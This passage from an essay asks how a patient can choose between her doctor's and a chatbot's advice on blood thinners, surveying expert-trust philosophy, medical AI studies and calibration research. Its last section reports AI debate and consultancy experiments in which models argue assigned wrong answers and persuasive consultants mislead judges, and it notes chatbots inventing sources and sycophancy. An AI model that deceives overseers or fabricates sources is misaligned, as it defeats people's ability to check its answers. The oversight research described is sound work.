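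Levy accepts that people use the signs, but he thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities also trusts people with degrees from them, while someone who trusts other institutions uses the same method and ends up trusting different people. On this view, people who reject climate science have usually reasoned from unreliable sources rather than forgotten to check credentials.

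The best reply combines Nguyen's point about visible results with the odds rule. A novice who trusts aeronautical engineers because planes stay in the air can see the planes for herself, so she isn't just relying on another institution. She can also learn from a sign without first settling the dispute, as long as the sign appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose that, across everyday disagreements, 90% of people who give the right answer have a relevant qualification, compared with 30% of those who give a wrong one (invented figures). The likelihood ratio is then 3. In a public dispute that has lasted for years, the wrong side has had time to recruit qualified supporters, so the two percentages may be almost equal and the ratio close to 1.

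Levy is therefore probably right about a televised debate on climate change but too pessimistic about ordinary disagreements. He himself concedes that repair records can help someone choose between two mechanics. He also agrees that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one from scratch, because the novice can build on whatever the experts agree about. And he accepts that long-standing patterns of training and citation distinguish real experts from cranks, though not from sophisticated imitators.

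Perhaps medical experts agree, and either the patient's doctor or the chatbot has got it wrong. In that case she could look for guidance from a professional body or ask a pharmacist what that body recommends. Levy would say that she is only extending her trust to the professional body. She has some independent reason for that trust, because she has seen medicine set bones and cure infections. But as with the brake pads, this reason is weaker than it looks, because those successes are little evidence about whether to stop blood thinners before a tooth is pulled.

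### How institutions check experts for the novice

Levy ends by calling for better institutions, having given up on better advice for novices. He compares the problem with one that traders faced as societies grew. Buyers no longer knew sellers personally, so a seller's reputation among neighbours could not guarantee the goods. Governments regulated some of the trade, and merchants set up trade associations and stock exchanges. Levy wants similar institutions for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people and genuine experts are easier to find than charlatans. He also warns that governments and companies would be tempted to abuse them.

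Medicine already has several ways of holding doctors accountable. A licensing board keeps out people who have not completed the training and can remove those who prove dangerous. Other doctors can criticise a colleague's advice, as Hardwig expected. An injured patient can sue, and a doctor with a poor reputation may lose referrals. The patient doesn't have to understand pharmacology to benefit, because other people have done some of the checking for her.

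Liability works partly by making carelessness expensive. Suppose a doctor isn't sure of the current advice on tooth extractions (all numbers here are invented). Looking it up would take time worth £10 and would cut his chance of a mistake from 5% to 1%. If one mistake in ten leads to a claim that costs him £20,000, looking it up saves him on average:

0.04 × 0.10 × £20,000 = £80

He therefore has a good financial reason to check. If only one mistake in a hundred leads to a claim, the saving drops to £8 and the risk of a claim is no longer enough to justify checking. He may check anyway because he cares about his patients or his reputation, but the patient can't infer from the law alone that he will.

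So accountability is evidence of care mainly where people discover mistakes and can trace them to whoever made them. It can also make advice worse, because patients are more likely to blame a doctor for a bleed than for a later clot. Criticism from researchers who count both bleeds and clots across many patients is more likely to protect the patient here.

### What stands behind a chatbot's answer

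A chatbot has no licence that a board could withdraw. Researchers scrutinise chatbots in published tests, but they usually test a version of the model on a set of questions. Nobody else sees the answer the patient gets in a private conversation unless she shows it to them.

A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger had a fairly easy case, because he could show what the chatbot had told him and how much money he had lost. A patient who developed a clot after following a chatbot's advice would also have to show that the advice caused it, and the developer would probably point to a warning not to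 use the product for medical decisions.

Developers do have reputations to lose, and may have more to lose than any single doctor. But a company with millions of users has reason to care mostly about its overall error rate and mistakes that make the news. The patient therefore has some reason to expect a decent product, but hardly any to think that someone took care over her particular answer.

But if a doctor reviews a chatbot's draft and sends it under his own name, he is accountable for the answer and could be sued or lose his licence if it is wrong. How far a novice can rely on this depends on how closely the doctor reads the draft. A doctor who approves forty messages in a lunch break will have checked very few of them carefully, even though he is accountable for them all.

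### Is a chatbot's answer testimony?

Hardwig's formula assumes that A has reasons for believing p. It is unclear whether a chatbot has beliefs or reasons, and philosophers disagree about whether its answers are testimony. On a demanding account, testifying means giving someone your word, so the speaker takes responsibility for the claim and the listener is entitled to complain if it turns out to be false. A chatbot can't testify in this sense if it has no intentions and nobody can sensibly blame it. On a looser account, any statement people can learn from counts as testimony, and chatbots produce many of these. A chatbot's answer can also be treated as an instrument reading, like the temperature on a thermometer.

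The classification affects how much evidence the novice needs. If Burge's rule of accepting what one hears by default covers only people who give their word, the patient needs positive evidence that the chatbot is reliable before she believes it. She would need the same evidence for a thermometer, but she can usually count on the manufacturer to have tested it for its one purpose. No one could test a chatbot on every question users might ask.

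The comparison with instruments also leaves out where a chatbot's sentences come from. Much of what a model produces about blood thinners derives from what doctors and researchers wrote, so its answer partly repeats their testimony without naming them. Hardwig says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, but the patient can't follow the chain back through the model's training. She can ask the chatbot for its sources and look them up to check that they exist, since chatbots sometimes invent sources and several lawyers have cited invented ones in court. If she finds real guidance from a professional body that fits her case, she can rely on that body instead of the chatbot.

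### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations". They argue that models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs" and that "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is a better word. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that bullshit, unlike a lie, need not be false or intended to deceive anyone about the facts, though the speaker does hide what he is up to.

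That definition requires an intention to mislead, and Hicks and colleagues are not confident that chatbots have any intentions at all. They therefore distinguish a strong sense of the word, which requires such an intention, from a weak one, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth. The weak sense fits language models fairly well, since a model without intentions can't care about anything.

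An AI model's answers can be reliable even if the model has no concern for the truth. A thermometer has no such concern either, and people still trust it to show whether a child has a fever. Training can likewise make a model more likely to answer correctly, although it can also reward confident guesses.

A chatbot's indifference does remove one reason to trust it. If a doctor tells a patient that he has checked the guideline, he is either telling the truth or lying, and most doctors would be ashamed to lie about it. Shame doesn't keep a chatbot from making the same claim falsely, so the patient can give the claim weight only if she knows that such statements from this chatbot are usually true.

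### Can a chatbot be an epistemic authority?

An epistemic authority is a source that a novice does well to defer to because it is much better placed than she is to get the answer right. The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues for counting some AI systems as authorities. Critics can object that human authorities hold beliefs and deliberately pass them on, while AI systems may do neither. Defenders can reply that a novice defers to get true answers, so the source's inner workings matter to her only if they affect how often she gets them.

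This reply fits some definitions of expertise better than others. Croce quotes a later definition of Goldman's, under which an expert is someone who can help laypeople solve problems they couldn't solve alone. A good enough chatbot could meet that definition, and could even more easily meet Coady's, which requires only that an expert be significantly better informed than most people in the community. Croce shows how little this can require with the example of Emma, who lives in a closed community led by a faith healer. On Coady's view, having read one introductory medical textbook is enough to make her the local expert. Croce's own definition requires the capacity to advance the field, so helping patients would not by itself make a chatbot an expert.

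Calling the chatbot an authority would not help the patient choose, however, because her doctor is also an authority, and a novice can't defer to two authorities who contradict each other. Emma's case also suggests that whether to defer to a source depends on who else is available. In her community it makes sense to follow the person with one textbook because the alternative is the faith healer, but it would stop making sense if a doctor moved in.

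A stronger objection from supporters of accountable institutions is that mistakes may go uncorrected for longer if novices defer to systems that nobody holds responsible, even if those systems make fewer mistakes at first. A human authority who gives bad advice may have to explain it, correct it and face penalties for it, and other people learn from the episode. This objection is a reason to make developers more accountable, but it gives a patient today little reason to reject a particular answer.

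### Institutions fail too, and experts can be hard to reach

American courts show that an institution can do a novice's checking badly. The Supreme Court requires federal judges to assess the scientific validity of expert evidence before a jury hears it. The legal scholar Beecher-Monas argues that many judges ignore the science and use convenient rules instead, so they exclude evidence that scientists find uncontroversial and admit evidence with no scientific basis. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* also questions whether judges can tell sound testimony from unsound. Judges are publicly accountable and higher courts can review their decisions, but this doesn't give them the scientific knowledge they lack.

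Scientific institutions have weaknesses. Levy notes that many scientists depend on grants for their salaries and that researchers have often chosen methods that produce publishable results over methods that find the truth. Interested parties can also imitate scientific institutions. The organisations that spread doubt about climate change set up parallel institutions and prizes, and they found distinguished allies, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. A novice looking for an accountable institution could easily find one of these instead.

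Even a perfect institution can't help someone who can't reach it. If the patient remembers her question on Sunday night and the extraction is at nine on Monday, she can't ask her licensed doctor in time. An out-of-hours line might help, if there is one and she can afford it. Hardwig observes that a novice is still better off relying on a lesser expert than on her own opinion. Whether a chatbot counts as a lesser expert depends on how often it is right about questions like hers, and she can't judge that from its lack of accountability.

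## Third view: follow whichever source has the better measured record

On the third view, the patient should worry less about licences and liability and find out how often her doctor and the chatbot are right about questions like hers. If the chatbot is right more often, she should follow it, even if nobody can explain how it reaches its answers.

Simple arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose the doctor and the chatbot have both answered the same 100 yes-or-no questions (all numbers here are invented). The chatbot got 90 right and the doctor 80. If they were both right on 75, then the chatbot alone was right on 15 and the doctor alone on 5. They disagreed on those 20 questions, and the chatbot was right about 15 of them. A different overlap would change the 15 and the 5 but not the difference between them:

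questions only the chatbot got right − questions only the doctor got right = 90 − 80 = 10

Someone who always sides with the source that has the better record will be right in most disagreements, whether or not the two sources tend to make the same mistakes. She should still trust that source less during a disagreement than its overall record suggests. This chatbot is right 90% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time when the doctor disagrees with it.

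### Clinical and statistical prediction

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl made the best-known case for going by measured records. He compared two ways of predicting something about a person, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In the clinical method, a professional makes the prediction by judging the available information. In the statistical or mechanical method, a formula calculates the prediction from the information. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the professionals.

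Researchers later collected 136 such studies. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, found that the mechanical method was almost always equal or superior. In a later preface to his book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies favouring the clinicians at no more than 5%. But Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that the formulas' advantage was modest, about 10% on average, and that mechanical prediction was substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In roughly half of the studies or more, the two methods performed about equally well.

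Professionals often object that they notice things a formula leaves out. Meehl illustrated this objection with a man who loves films. A formula may be right to predict that he will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Such exceptions occur, but professionals who are free to overrule a formula seem to find too many of them, and their predictions get worse as a result.

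The patient can apply the same caution. If the chatbot's answer is based on her taking warfarin, an older blood thinner, and her packet has a different name on it, she should disregard the answer, however good the chatbot's record is. But she shouldn't disregard it merely because she finds the doctor's explanation more convincing.

Formulas seldom replaced the professionals entirely, because somebody still had to interview the prisoner or examine the patient and record the results. People seem to be fairly good at collecting this kind of information and worse at combining it into a prediction. A patient who asks a chatbot has to collect the information herself.

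### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave the third view a philosophical basis in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They were writing about computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for anyone to check. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts an older one of Goldman's, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Durán and Formanek argue that a scientist can likewise be justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation without following its steps. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

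- tests of whether the program does its calculations correctly and whether its results match measurements
- checks on whether the result survives changes to the model's assumptions
- the history of successes and failures with similar simulations
- the expert knowledge that went into building it

A novice can make some use of the history if someone has published it, but she would need expertise to assess the other three. Even the history depends on people who know the right answers and are willing to report the failures, so under the third view she still has to trust the institutions that did the measuring.

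Critics of reliabilism also raise the generality problem: the process that produced an answer can be described more broadly or more narrowly. The patient's answer came from a language model, from a language model answering a medical question, and from a language model answering three hurried lines about blood thinners that left out her age. Each of these processes has its own success rate, and the theory doesn't specify which one matters. A chatbot accepts any question in any wording, but a parole formula takes the same few facts each time and answers a single question, so Meehl's formulas largely avoided the problem.

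### How AI systems compare with experts

To follow this view, the patient needs studies that compare the accuracy of chatbots and doctors. Many recent comparisons measured other qualities, such as empathy. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies from 2020 to 2025. In six of them, people rated replies from models and from doctors, and in five of those six the models' replies scored significantly higher for empathy. In one large study, raters found 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. The review excluded studies that measured only diagnostic accuracy. It found no randomised trials and lists unblinded raters among the possible sources of bias.

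Mental health research has the same limitation. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) took 90 questions the public had posted online and paired a licensed therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. A group of 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers without being told beforehand that a machine had written some of them. Both users and therapists rated the models' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive. The therapists also rated whether each answer was professionally acceptable, which is closer to accuracy, but no one checked the answers against an independent standard. Despite their ratings, 74% of participants would rather go to a human therapist for support.

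Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, compared models' advice about self-discipline with popular comments on Reddit, a discussion site. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others used to giving advice ranked the replies without knowing who had written them, and they preferred the models' replies. They ranked the replies for likely long-term benefit as well as immediate appeal, but nobody checked whether their predictions came true. The human comments came from strangers on the internet, so the study can't show how models compare with experts. It does suggest that a better general record doesn't guarantee better advice. GPT-5 was newer and scored higher on standard tests, but the older GPT-4o beat it on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to please people instead of advising them objectively.

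Studies that score accuracy are fairly favourable to the models. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), researchers at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into puzzles in which the player asks questions and orders tests before naming a diagnosis. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 80% correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20% on a sample of the cases. Another language model marked the diagnoses against the published ones, so writing style should have had little effect on the scores. But the doctors were generalists and could not use search engines or ask colleagues. Journals also tend to publish cases like these because they are unusual, so the 20% score doesn't show how often doctors are right in ordinary practice.

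Outside medicine, OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) gave models tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations had drawn from their own work. Other professionals in the same occupations compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the comparisons. The graders judged each piece of work as a whole, so presentation as well as accuracy affected the result. OpenAI and Microsoft both sell the kind of system they were testing, and have since released or adopted stronger models.

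A leading model given a full written description of a case is therefore probably at least as good at diagnosis as a generalist working from memory, so the patient has a reason to take the chatbot's answer seriously. But her question is about managing a medicine before a procedure, not diagnosis, and her doctor can look things up.

### Which record applies to her question?

The source with the better overall record can do worse on the kind of question the patient is asking. Suppose a test has 900 routine questions about medicines and 100 unusual ones (these numbers are again invented). The chatbot gets 95% of the routine questions right but 45% of the unusual ones, while the doctor gets 85% of both.

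| | Routine questions (900) | Unusual questions (100) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 855 right | 45 right | 90% |
| Doctor | 765 right | 85 right | 85% |

Someone with an unusual question should follow the doctor, even though the chatbot has the better score. A patient with an artificial heart valve might have such a question, since her risk of a clot is higher than most people's, but she might not know that this makes her question unusual.

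She could look for a narrower record, with questions closer to hers, but it would contain fewer answers. If a chatbot got 18 of 20 questions about blood thinners and dental work right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, so a doctor with a rate of 85% might be better or worse. A broader record would give a more precise rate, but for a group of questions that may not resemble hers. There is no formula for deciding how narrow the group should be.

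A simple count of right answers also gives every mistake the same weight. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a 2026 comparison of six chatbots on chronic cough. Their average accuracy was about 80%, and in each case the models overlooked significant clinical information. A patient cares more about a mistake that could cause a stroke than one that could cause a bleeding gum, but chatbots could average 80% while making either kind.

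### The model's record and its users' record

Even a record on exactly the right kind of question may mislead the patient if researchers gave the model a complete description that she wouldn't have given it. The best evidence on this is a randomised Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). It asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in written medical scenarios. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that led to their choice.

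Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions for each one. The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group who could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. The study collected 600 responses from each of the four groups and scored them against the doctors' answers. It also tested the models alone, giving them the full text of each scenario.

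| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

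Bean and colleagues examined the conversations and found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, far less often than when they had the full text. One reason was that participants left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to get emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

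An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned the right condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed "pretty confident". Another, more careful participant held back some information to test the model's suggestions against later.

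Some of the gap in the table comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a source that named more conditions had more chances to be right, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The level-of-care scores don't have this problem, and the gap there is much smaller. The models date from 2024, and the participants weren't really ill. Newer models may ask better questions, although Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users.

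Existing tests would not have predicted the result. The models usually passed a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam while the people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores for the different scenarios were unrelated to the real participants' scores.

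Other studies suggest that the result depends on the user and the case. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who could use a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who couldn't. Medical students know which symptoms matter, which may explain why they gained so much more than the public did. But the cases were also harder. None of the unaided students identified a rare blood vessel disease that 85% of those with a model got right. The Oxford scenarios described common conditions, which many people could find on a health website without a model.

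The patient should therefore ask how often people like her get the right answer when they use the chatbot. Researchers rarely publish that figure. She can improve her chances by entering the name and dose of every medicine she takes, stating why she takes the blood thinner, and asking the chatbot what other information it needs. Her doctor already has most of this information in her notes and was trained to ask for the rest.

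### Guessing from a few good answers

Most people never look up a chatbot's record. They ask it a few questions they can check and guess from the results how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

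People often sensibly didn't generalise. A right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to change what they expected of the model in arithmetic. When they did generalise, they could easily go wrong. After Llama 2, an open model from 2023, correctly answered an economics question that required a calculation, people were more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

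Vafa and colleagues used the judgements to train a program that predicts people's revised estimates. They then compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight models, using this score:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's estimated confidence that it will be right, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. An α of 1 describes a user who relies on the model whenever she is more than 50% confident, and an α of 99 describes one who insists on 99% confidence. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when α was 1 (0.569) and worst when α was 99 (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

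That ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best score in the second case was only 0.392. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. By that measure, people were a little over 60% confident in the wrong answers of both GPT-4 and the weakest model. For a novice, it matters more that seeing one answer did so little to help people anticipate errors in the next.

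Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) offer an explanation in *Human Learning about AI*. They think people assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. Difficulty is a good guide to what a person can do, since someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add. But although ChatGPT got 82% of 414 school mathematics problems right, compared with 67% for the average person, it was no more likely to make mistakes on the problems people found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on those problems, and they lost more confidence in it after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

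This assumption affected whom people relied on, even after a lot of experience. In another experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to a human or an AI and saw the result each time. The best policy was to use the AI for the hard problems and humans for the easy ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", only 15% used it for everything, and 73% found the best policy.

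Later evidence is mixed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams, and varied how many mistakes it made and whether they were on easy or hard diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that a successful diagram would earn them 50 cents. Those who had seen one mistake in ten bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five in ten bid 21 cents. But bids were similar whether the mistakes were on easy diagrams (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents), and the difference could be due to chance. People may not have strong expectations about which diagrams are hard for a machine, or they may care less about which diagrams a tool gets wrong once they know how often it fails.

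*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people were substantially better at predicting other people's choices than an AI's. So a chatbot's clear explanation of the patient's blood test last week gives her less reason to trust it about her blood thinners than the same explanation from a pharmacist would, because the pharmacist's explanation is evidence of training that also covered those drugs. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes assuming that competence in one part of a field extends to the whole of it as a fallacy of composition.

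### Can the model's own confidence fill the gap?

The average record would matter less if the patient could learn from the model which of its answers were likely to be wrong, but asking it directly is not much help. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models from three families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate.

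Overconfidence of this kind is a failure of calibration, and developers can correct it by scaling the estimates down. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because scaling leaves the right and wrong answers in the same order. Yona and colleagues cite research on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question several times. Its AUC averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. The best result for GPT-4 on medical questions in another study was also 0.79, and a smaller model scored only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. These are older models, but Yona and colleagues don't know of any method that comes close to 0.95 on questions that depend on knowledge.

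In their simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.71 had to withhold about half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. With an AUC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. The share fell below 5% only when the AUC reached about 0.95. Few people would keep using a chatbot that refused to answer half the questions it could have got right, so developers mostly let their models answer.

Yona and colleagues suggest that models should instead express their doubts accurately. A model would say "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" when it might well give a different one. This seems achievable because the model has to report only how consistent its answer is, not whether it is true. A patient who got an uncertain reply would have good reason to ring a pharmacist, but a confident reply would be a weaker reason not to, since the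 model might give the same wrong advice every time.

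## Fourth view: make the sources argue so that a novice can decide

The fourth view recommends a debate between two informed parties, with the novice as the judge. If a chatbot makes the same mistake every time, asking it again won't expose the mistake, but an opponent who knows the subject might. Goldman already counted an expert's failure to answer a rival as a sign against the expert. Debate formalizes this test with rules about who argues for which answer and for how long.

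### How a dispute shrinks to something a novice can check

People can often check one step of an answer they could never have worked out themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with the board game Go. A beginner who sees a single move by a very strong program can't tell whether it is good. But if a second copy of the program replies with the best move it can find, and the two copies play to the end, the beginner only has to count the score.

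Their example from mathematics shows how quickly a dispute can shrink. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576, and Bob says her total is wrong. The judge can't count them all, so he asks Alice for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to her original figure and that figure is wrong, at least one of the new totals must be wrong too. Bob says which, and Alice has to split that half again. Each round halves the range, so the number of rounds they need is:

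log₂(1,048,576) = 20

By then they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check for himself whether it is prime. He has done twenty additions and one primality test instead of more than a million tests.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose answers people can't check. Two systems state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave more true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. Each system needs to find only one flaw in the other's case, so the debate can follow a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant.

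The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, two skilled debaters who want to win should both be honest. Irving and colleagues used the theory of computing to argue that a judge capable only of simple checks could settle very complicated questions with the help of perfect debaters. They call this an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people. In their own experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them.

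### An invented debate about the tablets

Suppose the patient asks two pharmacists, Kate and Leo, to argue about her tablets. Kate defends the chatbot's answer and Leo defends the doctor's. (The dental guidance they cite is invented for this example.) Kate says that, under the guidance, patients should keep taking their tablets for a simple extraction. Leo replies that, under the same guidance, patients should stop taking them before any procedure with a high risk of bleeding, and that an extraction leaves an open wound. Kate answers that the guidance classes an extraction as high-risk only if the dentist removes more than three teeth.

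The patient doesn't know why the limit is three or how large either risk is. But she can check Kate's quotation against the guidance, and she can see that her appointment letter mentions only one tooth. Kate wins the argument if Leo has nothing to add.

How much the patient can trust this result depends on Leo's knowledge and effort. There may be a better argument for stopping, for example that the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly, but Leo will raise it only if he knows it and wants to use it. If he is badly informed or bored, his silence is very weak evidence that no better argument exists. The debate also doesn't test anything both pharmacists accept. If the guidance is out of date and neither of them knows it, the patient won't find out from the debate.

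### Consultancy

To test whether an opponent makes a difference, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one informed party, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The consultant's recommendation alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the judge can learn only from the arguments.

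Consultancy is a much harsher test than asking an ordinary chatbot, because the consultant is told to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed it to represent the worst case of training a model on ratings from people who can't tell true answers from answers that merely sound true.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

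Michael and colleagues needed judges who knew less than the debaters, so they used questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, decided when to stop, and gave each answer a probability. The score for judging was:

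score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here p is the final probability the judge assigned to the right answer, and t is how many times the judge asked for another round. A judge who assigned 90% to the right answer lost 0.15 points, one who assigned 50% lost 1 point, and one who assigned 10% lost 3.3 points. Judges therefore had reason to report their doubts honestly and to stop when another round was unlikely to help.

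Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could respond to the judge's final reasoning. When GPT-4, a leading model at the time, argued instead, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggested that GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive well enough for an opponent to help the judge.

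Earlier experiments with debates of only one or two turns had found no benefit either. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed their better result to longer debates, judges who couldn't see the story at all, and the chance to ask questions.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clear benefit from AI debaters. The study used the same kind of story, three rounds of argument and a tool that verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Debate brought the judges close to the 89% that people who could read the stories had scored on such questions in earlier tests.

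Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for instance by having them write several versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

### Debates about facts people already have views on

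Many people already have opinions about medicine, unlike about a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judged several claims that researchers had already checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o argued either both sides of a claim (debate) or only one (consultancy), citing sources, and judges could question it over three rounds. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

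The consultancy average combines large shifts in both directions. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge gave it up about half the time. When the consultant argued for a judge's wrong answer, the judge kept it 81% of the time. Consultancy also made judges overconfident. Rahman and colleagues calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the result, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

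The most recent of these studies most closely resembles an ordinary person reading a modern chatbot's answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed the decisions of 507 people in five experiments. Each question offered one true and one false statement on one of ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest.

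Participants first chose a statement and rated their confidence. In the debate experiments they then read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with separate instructions to defend one of the statements. Each copy wrote three turns of up to 100 words, and the readers couldn't ask questions. In the consultancy experiment, a single copy defended one statement and the participant questioned it. Everyone then answered again. In one debate experiment the second question was a different one on the same topic, and the results there were inconclusive. The other four gave these figures:

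| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two chatbots | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The figures on the right are from before any discussion. Only the first of the three increases was too large to be plausibly due to chance after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran.

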